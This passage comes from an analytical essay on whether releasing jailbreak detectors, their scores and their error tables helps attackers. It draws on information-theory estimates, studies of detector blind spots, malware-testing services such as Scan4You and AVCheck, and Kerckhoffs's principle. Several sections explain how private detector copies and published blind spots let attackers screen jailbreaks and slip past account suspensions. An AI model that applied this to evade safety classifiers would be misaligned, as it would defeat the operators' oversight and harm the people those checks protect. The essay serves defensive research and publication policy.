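Suppose the owner of a combination lock with 1,000 settings has forgotten the code. The lock has no hint written on it, but the owner can still find the code by trying settings, because the lock opens only for the right one. If the owner couldn't see whether the lock had opened, trying settings would be useless.

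A detector's verdicts sort jailbreak attempts in the same way, into those it would flag and those it would pass. Suppose the invented probe would flag 19 of 20 attempts. Attackers without any verdicts have to send the attempts to the product one by one, and the operator sees an average of 9.5 flagged requests before the one that passes. Attackers with a private copy of the probe can send that one first. So although the probe generates no text, its verdicts change which request reaches the product first and how much warning the operator gets.

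A detector helps an attacker only partly, because it doesn't write the attempts and its verdict doesn't show whether the chat model will answer a request that gets through. A score reveals somewhat more than a verdict. If the threshold is 0.5, attempts scoring 0.51 and 0.99 are both flagged, and only the scores show that the first nearly passed.

### How much one answer can reveal

Information theory measures what an answer reveals in bits, where one bit is what someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a detector flags a share p of the inputs it receives, one verdict carries on average at most

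H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The formula weights how surprising each answer is by how often it occurs. At p = 0.02, for example, the answer "flagged" is rare and carries about 5.6 bits. The answer "passed" comes 98% of the time and carries about 0.03 bits. The weighted average is about 0.14 bits.

| Share of inputs flagged | Most that a verdict can carry, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
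| 95% (jailbreaks sent to the invented probe) | 0.29 bits |
| 2% | 0.14 bits |
| 1% (harmless requests sent to the invented probe) | 0.08 bits |
| 0% or 100% | 0 bits |

How much an attacker learns from a detector's verdict depends on the share of their own inputs that pass, which can be very different from the share of ordinary traffic that passes. Attackers learn the most from a verdict when about half of their attempts pass.

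A score with 100 equally likely levels can carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is roughly 47 times the limit for a verdict at p = 0.02. Real scores are rarely spread so evenly. If 90% of inputs receive the lowest level and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99, the limit drops to about 1.1 bits.

These numbers are all upper limits. The formula is for someone who knows only the overall share, and anyone who can already guess the verdict learns less. Slightly rewording a request also adds little information, because the verdict is mostly the same as for the original. And some of the information can be useless, such as whether the detector flags a soup recipe.

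An answer can be useful even if it carries few bits of information. Checking a lottery ticket gives almost no information on average, because the answer is nearly always "no", but the rare "yes" is worth a great deal. An attacker whose attempts nearly always fail is in a similar position. Counting bits is therefore a good way to compare kinds of output but a poor way to estimate harm.

How much a score adds to a verdict also depends on the model. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice from a fixed list, a probability of "yes" or a rating on a scale instead of prose. In one test, they tried to infer private facts about users, such as gender or age group, from Jev's answers to a question about something else. Jev's choices alone revealed every fact they tested, so its probabilities added nothing.

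For NanoJev, a smaller model that the researchers ran themselves, the choices revealed nothing. The probabilities correctly revealed a user's gender in 73% of cases but heart disease in only 51%, about the same as chance. Hiding the probabilities would therefore have protected users of the small model but not users of the large one. The test concerned privacy, so its percentages don't carry over to jailbreak detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that a bare verdict is always safe to release.

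### A released copy and a hosted service

The number of answers attackers can collect may matter more than the content of each one. Imagine that a hosted scoring service allows 500 queries a day and returns only verdicts, with p at 0.02. One account can collect at most about 71 bits a day. A released copy that checks 100 texts a second can check 8.64 million a day, which raises the ceiling to about 1.2 million bits. Nobody would learn close to that much, because answers overlap, but the owner can limit queries only on the hosted service.

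The owner of a hosted service can also log every query and suspend an account that submits hundreds of variations on one request. Logged attempts can become training examples for the next version of the detector, so attackers who test jailbreaks there risk making them easier to detect. These controls depend on somebody reading the logs, and an attacker may spread queries over many accounts. But the owner at least has a chance of noticing an attack. Once thousands of people have downloaded a detector, the owner can't see how they use it on their own machines or recall the file.

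One disadvantage of a released copy for attackers is that it doesn't change after release. If a product's operator retrains its own detector every week, an old copy gradually becomes worse at predicting what the product will flag.

Researchers have good reasons to want both hosted and local tools. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) released two versions of a tool that grades how well jailbreaks work. One is a set of grading instructions for a large hosted model. The other is a small model, with about 2 billion parameters, that runs on a single graphics processor. AI researchers in their informal survey were evenly split over which kind they preferred. They note that results from a hosted model may change when its provider updates it, while a local model gives reproducible results and full access to its workings. Attackers would value a local copy for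 much the same reasons.

Judging attempts is cheap in either form. In 2024, using a small hosted model, Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their test questions and grade the replies in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

The product also reveals verdicts, because a user who is refused learns that something stopped the request. A published scoring service may therefore add little to what attackers can already learn from the product, especially if its owner watches it closely. A released copy of the detector lets attackers test many prompts in private, which the product does not.

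### Warnings and tests from jailbreak research

Souly and colleagues considered in their ethics statement how attackers might use their grading tool. They had built it because many jailbreak papers counted an attack as a success whenever the model failed to refuse, even if the reply was useless. Their tool checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

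score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply with nothing specific or convincing in it. A reply rated 0.5 for being specific and 1 for being convincing scores 0.75.

Souly and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.08, against 0.58 for a simple search for refusal phrases. This accuracy helps researchers, but it also makes the tool more useful to anyone looking for a jailbreak that works. They acknowledge that the release helps "both jailbreak researchers and malicious attackers" to measure success, and write that in the worst case it could make automated searches for jailbreaks more effective than they are with existing graders.

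Souly and colleagues had not tested whether the scores stay accurate when someone tries to maximise them, so they found the risk difficult to assess. They expected the damage to be small and judged the benefit to research greater. They gave this warning in 2024 without measuring the risk. It also concerns a tool that judges replies, which helps show whether the model gave harmful help, while a jailbreak detector on the input side helps show whether a request will get through. But they clearly did not think a tool was free of risk just because its useful output was a score.

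A defence that deceives attackers offers more direct evidence. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) address automated programs that try a jailbreak, judge the reply and revise the attempt. They argue that a refusal helps such a program because it shows the last attempt failed. In their system, when the chat model refuses, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks like forbidden help. A third model checks whether this reply would fool a judge, and the system sends it in place of the refusal. If the deception works, the attack program records a success and stops.

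Zhao and colleagues state the assumption behind this in symbols. Let Sⱼ be the attacker's own verdict on a reply, with 1 for "harmful", and let S₉ be the true answer, which the attacker cannot see. The defender wants replies for which

Sⱼ × (1 − S₉) = 1

so the attacker's judge must answer 1 when the truth is 0. This is possible only because the attacker relies on an imperfect judge. In terms of bits, if every attempt appeared to succeed, p would be 1 and the attacker's verdicts would carry no information at all.

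The tests of the defence covered four attack programs, six chat models and four sets of harmful questions, for a total of 96 combinations. With the defence in place, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in 48 of these combinations. Averaged over attacks and question sets, success rates fell by between 11 and 61 percentage points, depending on the model.

Drops of that size suggest that these programs depend heavily on their judges. But by default, the attackers' judge was the same language model that the defender practised on, which may have made the deception easier. The main experiments also used existing attack programs with their usual settings, none of which had been adapted to the defence. A person who tried to follow the fake instructions would presumably eventually discover that they were worthless.

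Releasing a detector might also weaken this defence. If the system sends a fake reply whenever the detector flags a request, attackers with their own copy can check whether their request was flagged and, if so, distrust the reply. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, so it is unknown how much of the protection would remain.

An October 2026 study of Jev tests the idea behind premise 1 more generally. Wang and colleagues found that restricting the model to typed answers did not prevent misuse. The same model was also a good detector. After they adjusted its threshold, it correctly classified between 87% and 99% of the texts in six security-related collections, which included jailbreaks and harmful replies.

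Unlike most jailbreak detectors, Jev lets its users ask any question they like. The invented probe only scores whether a text looks like a jailbreak. A guard model that accepts a new description of harm from its user falls in between. The finding on Jev disproves the general rule that a tool is harmless if it generates no text, but it doesn't show that a narrow detector helps attackers much.

### Criminal services that tested malware

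Antivirus scanners have a longer history than jailbreak detectors. A scanner checks files and reports whether they look like malware, which is software written to damage computers or steal from their users. For years, criminals have paid services to test their malware against many scanners before using it on victims.

One such service was Scan4You, which Ruslans Bondars operated from Latvia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, it ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had at least thousands of users. They paid to learn whether antivirus software, including the software that protected large American retailers, banks and government agencies, would detect their malware.

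One Scan4You customer tested malware that criminals then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States. The intrusion cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer used the service while developing Citadel, a malware program that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer connected Scan4You directly to the toolkit, so that users could scan their malware without visiting the Scan4You website.

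A jury convicted Bondars in May 2018 of two conspiracy charges and one charge of computer intrusion that included aiding and abetting. A senior official said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cyber-Criminal Residing in Latvia Convicted* that Bondars had "helped hackers test and improve the malware" behind hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. That September, a judge found that losses totaled $20.5 billion and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

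Scan4You's secrecy toward antivirus companies was as important as the scan results it gave its customers. Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with those companies and warn their users that they do, so a criminal who tests malware there gives a sample to the people most likely to block it. Scan4You let its users upload files anonymously and promised to share nothing. Although it was a hosted service, it gave customers much of the privacy they would have had running a released copy themselves.

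Others kept offering the same kind of service after the conviction. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest such services in the world. The police consider a good testing service "essential for carrying out malware attacks". They also say such services abuse legal antivirus software, so the scanners' makers had not built them for this purpose.

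The authorities seized AVCheck and related sites that sold crypting, the use of software to make malware hard for scanners to detect. American investigators had bought services from the sites undercover and concluded that they were designed for cybercrime, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. Crypting services cost from $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests a customer wanted.

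The Netherlands Police say that the investigation of AVCheck produced key evidence about its users as well as its administrators, so its customers did not have complete privacy. The police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn users, which nobody could have done to people running scanners on their own machines. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports that Dutch police later arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running the service.

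Customers who keep paying for verdicts are better evidence that the verdicts are valuable than a researcher's worry about what might happen. The financial losses are weaker evidence because they include everything the customers' malware did, and some of it would probably have worked without any testing. In the formula for uplift, the losses belong to A(with), and nobody knows A(without). The convictions are no precedent for blaming researchers who publish a detector in good faith, because they concern a man who knowingly sold help to criminals.

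Defenders of detection papers can reply that malware testing was useful for two further reasons that may not apply to jailbreaks. Customers could test against the same products their victims used, and malware that gets past a scanner usually does what its developer wrote it to do.

### Two hurdles after a public detector

An attempt that passes a public detector may still fail against the different detector that protects a product. If it passes that one too, the model behind it may refuse. Suppose that attempts which pass the public detector have a 0.3 chance of passing the deployed one, and that the model complies with 0.2 of those. Then the chance of success is

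0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

or 6%. As in Yin and colleagues' formula, the second number covers only attempts that pass, which may differ from the rest. If a request needs heavy disguise to get past a detector, for instance, the model may not understand it well enough to help.

Multiplying the two numbers shows that an attempt that passes a public detector is still far from a working jailbreak. That doesn't mean the detector gave little uplift, because uplift depends on how well attackers would have done without it. The table compares invented cases, and in each one an unscreened attempt has a 0.05 chance of passing the deployed detector.

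| What attackers can check first | Chance of passing the deployed detector | Chance that the model complies | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| An unrelated public detector | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| A partly similar public detector | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| An exact copy of the deployed detector | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| An exact copy, with a model that rarely refuses | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

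In the third case the success rate is only 6%, but that is six times the rate without a public detector. In the second case the public detector gives attackers no uplift, because passing it doesn't help predict whether a prompt will pass the deployed one. The reply about different detectors is therefore strongest when the 0.3 is close to the rate that unscreened attempts achieve anyway, and a low number alone is not enough to support it.

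### When passing one detector means passing another

Detectors can disagree widely. In Fomin's test, at least 60% of the plainly harmful requests must have got past PromptGuard 2 but not Llama Guard, because Llama Guard flagged so many more of them. These two detectors are designed to detect somewhat different things, so detectors with the same purpose would probably agree more often.

AVCheck's business also fits the view that detectors differ. The service tested malware against various antivirus programs, which would have been pointless if malware that passed one scanner passed them all. This support is only indirect, because antivirus scanners and jailbreak detectors work differently. AVCheck also suggests a limit to the reply, since attackers who can test against several public detectors may learn more about an unknown detector than they would from any single one.

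The reply fails completely when the deployed detector is the public one, as when a small company runs an open guard model unchanged, because attackers then have an exact copy to test against. The reply is weaker, but still has some force, when the deployed detector is only related to the public one. Both may have been trained on the same public collections of jailbreaks, or a laboratory may have developed its product's probe from a published research probe. In either case, the detectors could miss the same jailbreaks even though their weights differ.

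A deployed system is better protected if it checks more than the public detector does. If the public detector reads only requests and the product also checks answers, a request that passes the detector can still lead to an answer that the product blocks. A company that uses an open guard model can get some of this protection by adding its own check after it, as long as that check doesn't miss the same things.

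Authors could test for the problem before they publish by taking a fixed set of known jailbreaks and measuring what share pass another detector, first among the whole set and then among those that pass their own. If the two rates are about equal, the new detector reveals little about the other. A large gap would mean that the first reply is weak for detectors like it. The result would apply only to the detectors tested, and authors rarely know which one a company runs.

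### When the model complies

Some experimental evidence supports the reply that the model must still comply. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusal training. Dolphin rarely refuses anything, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to respond tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied.

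So a request can get past both a detector and the model's refusals and still produce a vague or wrong answer. But this was only a tendency, and a few jailbreaks worked very well. When Souly and colleagues took the best jailbreak for each question, average scores were between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on the three models they tested. Attackers can concentrate on the best attempts, so the average jailbreak is a poor guide to what they can achieve. Newer models may well be harder to jailbreak, as AISI's longer testing times suggest.

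The compliance rate can also be far higher than the 0.2 in the example. In Sharma and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal training blocked only 14% of the jailbreaks, so the detectors did most of the blocking. The reply fails for any product where the company relies on its detector because the model seldom refuses a good jailbreak.

People can download some models with no refusal training and run them without a detector, so such models are a weaker objection to this argument than they might seem. Souly and colleagues point out that these models were freely available in 2024 but less capable than the leading commercial ones. Most of the danger from jailbreaks therefore came from capable models that only a company could run, and the operators of those models can watch for repeated failures.

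Repeated attempts weaken both replies. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 46% after 10 attempts and about 71% after 20. These figures are probably too high because real attempts resemble one another, but the relevant measure is still the chance of success across all the attempts the operator allows.

An operator can limit repeated attempts by suspending accounts. Suppose it suspends an account at the fifth flagged request. By the numbers in the table, attackers without a public detector have about a 5% chance of success before the suspension. Those who first screen their attempts with a public detector partly similar to the deployed one have about a 34% chance, because fewer of their requests are flagged. The suspension still stops most of them, provided that they can't open another account.

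## Does it matter that the paper contains no attack instructions?

Premise 2 of the argument for minimal risk, that a detection paper gives no attack instructions, is usually true. But when an operator suspends accounts after a few flagged requests, attackers also benefit from learning which attempts to skip.

### Instructions and descriptions

Readers can follow working instructions for getting past a detector without knowing how the detector works. A description gives them only facts about the detector, such as which features it relies on or which jailbreaks were missing from its training data, and they have to work out for themselves how to use those facts.

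A student with a leaked answer sheet only has to copy it. If the teacher instead mentions that the exam will cover two of the book's twenty chapters, the student still has to learn those two but can skip the other eighteen.

Descriptions can shorten an attacker's search in the same way. Suppose that exactly one of 20 known kinds of jailbreak gets past a detector, and that a paper lists the 18 kinds the detector trained on. If the kind that passes is one of the other two, a reader has 2 candidates left instead of 20, which is worth

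log₂(20 / 2) ≈ 3.3 bits

If a detector flags 95% of jailbreaks, each verdict gives an attacker at most 0.29 bits of information on average. At that rate, the attacker would need about a dozen verdicts to learn as much without the paper, so the paper saves them about a dozen attempts even though it doesn't recommend any attack.

Skilled testers do look for a defence's weaknesses in the paper that describes it. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers tested thirteen published defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning models. They began by reading each paper for reasons the defence might fail. They were experts checking other people's results, and a less skilled reader would probably learn less from the same papers.

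### What readers can learn from each part

| Part of the paper | Use to a defender | Possible use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Rebuild the detector, estimate its cost, compare it with others | Learn what kind of signal affects the score |
| Training sources | Check whether they resemble the defender's own traffic | Guess what the detector has never seen |
| Error table | Decide where to add training data or a second detector | See where the miss rate is highest |
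| Limitations | Avoid relying on the detector where it is unsuitable | Learn what the authors expect to fail or did not test |

The method section is usually long, but on its own it may help attackers least. An attacker who knows that a probe reads one middle layer of a chat model still doesn't know which requests score low there. Finding out would take further work and access to the model.

A list of training sources can be more revealing, because detectors often miss attacks unlike those in their training data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026), using a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmful. On two of the four chat models they used, it caught about 1% or less of the jailbreaks made with one technique. They then replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts resembling those jailbreaks and reset the threshold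 to keep the false alarm rate the same. After this change, the detector caught every jailbreak made with that technique. Adding 200 ordinary harmful prompts instead made almost no difference.

Defenders can use this finding to repair a detector, but on both models the repaired detector caught fewer jailbreaks from the other eleven families. On a third model, the same change didn't help with the family it was meant for, and average detection of the other families fell from 47% to just under 10%.

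Attackers can use a list of a detector's training sources to guess what it will miss, but the guess may be wrong. When Fomin left one collection of attacks out of his probe's training data, the probe still caught 99% of that collection.

An error table has to be detailed to be much use to defenders. Fomin's probe caught 91% of one unfamiliar collection of plainly harmful requests and 43% of another. Reporting only the average would hide that gap from the people who need to fix it. Authors therefore can't easily make the table less useful to attackers without also making it less useful to defenders.

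Describing a detector's limitation can come very close to giving an attack instruction. Fomin reports that two widely used detectors cannot process one type of input received by AI agents, which are models set up to take actions such as sending email. A company that runs agents needs to know this before it relies on either detector, but an attacker can easily infer from it that attacks placed in that type of input could get past both.

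### The experiment in *When Benchmarks Lie*

Fomin's main result concerns the area under the ROC curve, a common way to grade detectors. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". As an operator lowers a detector's threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both rise from 0 to 1. The ROC curve plots one against the other at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is 1 if every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless prompt:

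AUC = P(score of attack > score of harmless prompt)

with a tie counting as half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Fomin's 18 datasets contain roughly 105,000 prompts, 47% of which are malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something a model reads, such as an email, to take control of it. Six datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless text. If every office email in the training data is harmless, a probe can score well by learning to recognize office emails, without learning anything about attacks.

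The datasets produce different activations in a model. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from those activations, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

The usual test of his probes draws training and test prompts from the same datasets. He split the prompts into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The stricter test holds out one whole dataset at a time, and it took 17 rounds because he merged two datasets that had the same set-up.

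For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model from Meta, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match exactly. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, and on three other chat models the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

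### What buyers and attackers can learn from the result

A company that buys a detector will run it on its own users' text, which the detector wasn't trained on. On one large collection of attacks, Fomin's probe was right 99.5% of the time when its training data included other prompts from the same source, and 79.4% of the time when it didn't. A buyer who expected the detector to miss one attack in 200 might find that it misses about one in five. The two percentages come from different samples of the collection, so the gap is approximate.

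The rate of false alarms also varies between collections of prompts. The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts in one unfamiliar collection of everyday instructions but 17.4% in a collection of office emails, so a buyer who wants to screen email would learn little from the first figure.

Even an AUC from a strict test can mislead buyers, because it averages over all thresholds and an operator uses only one. Suppose every jailbreak in a family gets the same score, higher than 92% of harmless prompts. The AUC for that family is 0.92. But an operator who accepts only 5% false alarms has to set the threshold above that score, so the detector catches none of the family.

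Tehabsim and colleagues found gaps of this kind in real detectors. They tested four detectors on each of four chat models. The detectors use the model's internal state, and their thresholds were meant to allow 5% false alarms. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one family despite an AUC of 0.85 or higher for that family.

*GuardNet* (2026), which presents a detector built from several small neural networks, cites Fomin's finding that the usual way of dividing data inflates AUC.

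Attackers learn from the same result that blind spots exist, but less than one might expect about where they are. Each figure in the stricter test comes from a probe that was not trained on the dataset it was tested on. A finished detector would normally be trained on all the datasets and would probably do better on each one. Its remaining blind spots would mostly be inputs unlike anything in the benchmark, and Fomin has no figures for those.

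His results for released detectors such as PromptGuard 2 give an attacker more direct evidence, because companies can download those programs and run them as they are. But attackers can also download them and measure the same weaknesses themselves.

### Is a blind spot harder to exploit than to discover?

Fomin responds to the worry about misuse by arguing that attackers already get past detectors, and that exploiting a blind spot of the kind he measured is harder than discovering it by experiment. This shows that his paper carries little risk only if attackers who have the paper do hardly any better than those who rely on trial and error.

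That would be true if failed attempts had almost no consequences. Suppose again that one of 20 kinds of jailbreak passes a detector. Attackers who try the kinds in random order need 10.5 attempts on average, while those with an accurate error table need one. If nobody counts failed attempts, the difference hardly matters. But if the operator suspends an account at the fifth flagged request, attackers without the table have only a 25% chance of finding the right kind before they are suspended, while attackers with the table are certain to find it.

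The reply would also hold if the published blind spots were not those of the detector that attackers actually face. Let q be the chance that the kind of jailbreak the table points to is the one that passes the deployed detector. Attackers who try that kind first, and then others at random until the suspension, succeed with probability

q + (1 − q) × 4/19

If the table is no better than a random guess, q is 1/20 and the result is 25%, the same as without the paper. If the table is right half the time, the result is about 61%.

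Some evidence suggests that q could be low. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only which 1,600 examples one detector used for comparison, its detection rate for one family on one chat model varied from 0% to 100%. A small change of threshold closed another gap, raising detection of a family from 11% to 100% while the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An attacker who doesn't know the operator's examples or threshold can't be sure that a published gap is still there. But q is close to 1 when a company runs a released detector unchanged.

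Requests in the blind spot might also get past the detector but draw no useful answer. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only 3 contained harmful help that someone could act on. But their chat models were small and mostly from 2023 and 2024, and a more capable model might give more useful answers.

Their results count against one part of the reply, because exploiting the blind spots took no special skill, at least in getting past the detector. The attacker they assumed sends published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector, and this was enough to expose the blind spots in 11 of the 16 combinations. This also supports Fomin's other point, that attackers can find many failures without reading his paper.

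Fomin didn't test his reply. His experiments involve no attacker, and he writes in his limitations section that a detector may do well in his strict test and still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. A direct test would give two equally skilled groups the same detector and the same number of attempts, and let only one group read the paper. The result would depend on the detector and the number of attempts allowed, so one test could not settle the question for every detection paper.

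### Why better testing makes the premise harder to satisfy

A detector tested only on old attacks will look better than it is, because real attackers can change their approach when something fails. Reviewers therefore ask for adaptive tests, in which people who know the defence try to defeat it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this evaluation the "most important section" of any paper that develops a defence. They say tests against attackers who do not adapt are necessary but of very limited use.

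Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests several prompt injection defences against both. On one small chat model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

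A defence paper that reports such tests properly will contain knowledge of attacks. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to describe the attacks they tried, including all the settings, and to release the code and the trained model they tested. Their advice dates from 2019, when most of this research dealt with image classifiers and the attacks were often academic exercises. They thought, for example, that few real attackers had a financial reason to fool a self-driving car with an altered road sign. People have stronger reasons to get past a jailbreak detector, so the same openness may do more harm.

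One version of the paper on the invented probe might report only that the probe detected 95% of 1,000 old jailbreaks. Another might add that the rate fell to 60% when skilled testers were asked to defeat the probe, and explain how they did it. Only the first version satisfies premise 2, but its evaluation is weaker, and a company that believed the 95% figure might rely on the probe far more than it should. If journals or conferences treated premise 2 as a sign of responsible research, they would reward authors for testing less.

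Authors could instead publish the 60% and leave out the method. Buyers would then know that the probe is weaker than it seems, and attackers would learn little more than that a way past it exists. But other researchers couldn't check the number. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks in such tests often fail because of a mistake by the tester, so the true rate might be 20% and nobody outside the team could tell. Missing details also slow down checking. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 analysis of several defences in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

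Some papers face this conflict less than others. Fomin and Tehabsim and colleagues mainly set out to reveal weaknesses, and a detector that fails against old jailbreaks is weak regardless of how it would do in an adaptive test. Researchers who claim their detector is strong need the adaptive test. Piet and colleagues report very low miss rates for their continuously retrained detector, but they assume the attacker either doesn't know about it or doesn't try to evade it.

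### Which papers satisfy the premise

Fomin's paper satisfies premise 2 on any reasonable reading. He prints one sample jailbreak in an appendix to show how a version of his detector computes a score, but the detector flags it. A paper on the invented probe would also satisfy the premise, even if it included a full error table and a list of training sources. So would a paper that gives only the success rate of an adaptive test.

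A paper that explains how its testers defeated the detector does not meet the condition of containing no attack instructions. The paper by Piet and colleagues does not meet it as worded either, since it comes with a public dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023. A finished jailbreak is at least as useful as an instruction because the reader can simply copy it. Piet and colleagues defend the release on different grounds, arguing that the techniques were already public and that the benefits significantly outweigh the risks.

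The paper by Tehabsim and colleagues is a borderline case. They introduced no new technique, but combined published jailbreak wording with 850 harmful requests to check that a gap was not limited to one request, and they made their code and evaluation materials public.

Some authors promise only that they introduce no *new* attacks, which is an easier standard to meet. Piet and colleagues meet it, and that judgement seems fairer, because old public jailbreaks probably give attackers little help. But the error table in the example with 20 kinds of jailbreak contains no attacks, so it also meets this standard, and it raises an attacker's chance of getting past the detector from 25% to as much as 100%.

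## Whether keeping a detector secret protects it

If an accurate error table can raise an attacker's chance of success from 25% to 100%, that is a reason to keep such tables secret, and perhaps everything else about the detector too. Cipher designers have argued since the nineteenth century that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. But their argument relies on ciphers having a secret key, and detectors mostly have no equivalent.

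### The case against secret designs

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883, lists six requirements for a military cipher system, which an army has to use for years and can't replace whenever it likes. One requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

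Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, code books and machines, not the key. So many people carried these that the enemy might capture a copy in any battle. ARCSI, a French association of cipher specialists, quotes his closing line that the more secrecy a military cipher system requires, the less it is worth.

The mathematician Claude Shannon built the same idea into his theory of ciphers in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used" and calls this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". The enemy doesn't know which of many possible keys the sender chose. If a system has only one possible key, an enemy who knows the system can read every message.

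Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied the idea to computers as the principle of open design. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design, and not on attackers' ignorance. They give three reasons:

- Many reviewers can examine an open design without weakening it.
- Sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough.
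- Nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

*Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a university computer security course, reproduces the original pages. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* still describes the principle as one of the main ones for designing modern ciphers.

The advice works for ciphers because the only secret, the key, is small and easy to replace. A modern key of 128 random bits fits on one line of paper and has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If it leaks, the owner can easily generate another that is just as good. A nearly correct key is also useless, because a good cipher produces gibberish if even one bit of the key is wrong.

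Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse everything except what it has a reason to allow. They warn that mistakes in a mechanism that works the other way round tend to let people in, and may go unnoticed in normal use. A jailbreak detector works that way, since it allows everything except what it recognises as a jailbreak. Knowing a detector's mistakes may therefore be enough to get past it, while someone who knows how a good cipher works still needs the key.

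### What could serve as a detector's key

A good cryptographic key is easy to keep secret, hard to infer and easy to replace. A detector contains several secrets that might serve as its key.

**The weights.** A company can restrict access to a detector's weights to a few employees if it runs the detector on its own servers, but not if it releases the weights. Attackers don't need the exact weights in either case, because two probes with different weights can give the same verdict on almost every input. Unlike a close copy of a cipher key, a close copy of a detector is nearly as useful as the original, and attackers may be able to train one on the same public data. An operator who wants to replace the weights also can't just rerun a repeatable training procedure like Fomin's on the same data, because it would produce the same weights.

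**The threshold** is a single number, which an operator can hide easily and change in seconds, but it has few useful values. If the operator chooses among five settings from 0.5 to 0.9, hiding the choice withholds at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information. Most attackers don't need to know the setting. An attempt that scores 0.2 passes at all five, so a secret threshold protects only against attempts with scores close to it.

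**The training data** can be public, private or a mixture. Private examples, such as jailbreaks from the operator's own logs, are harder to guess than a threshold, although the people who sent them know part of the collection. New examples arrive constantly, but somebody has to label them. Tehabsim and colleagues could open or close a gap just by changing the detector's comparison examples, so an outsider who doesn't know the examples would have trouble predicting the gaps. But different data may only move the gaps, and attackers can still find them by chance.

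**A random choice of detector** comes closest to a cipher key. Suppose an operator has several detectors and picks one at random for each input. The operator chooses after the input arrives, so nobody can steal the choice beforehand, and past choices don't help predict the next one. The key changes with every input, so the operator never has to replace it separately. The weakness is that there are few possible keys. With two detectors, the key is one bit long, and an attacker guesses it correctly half the time.

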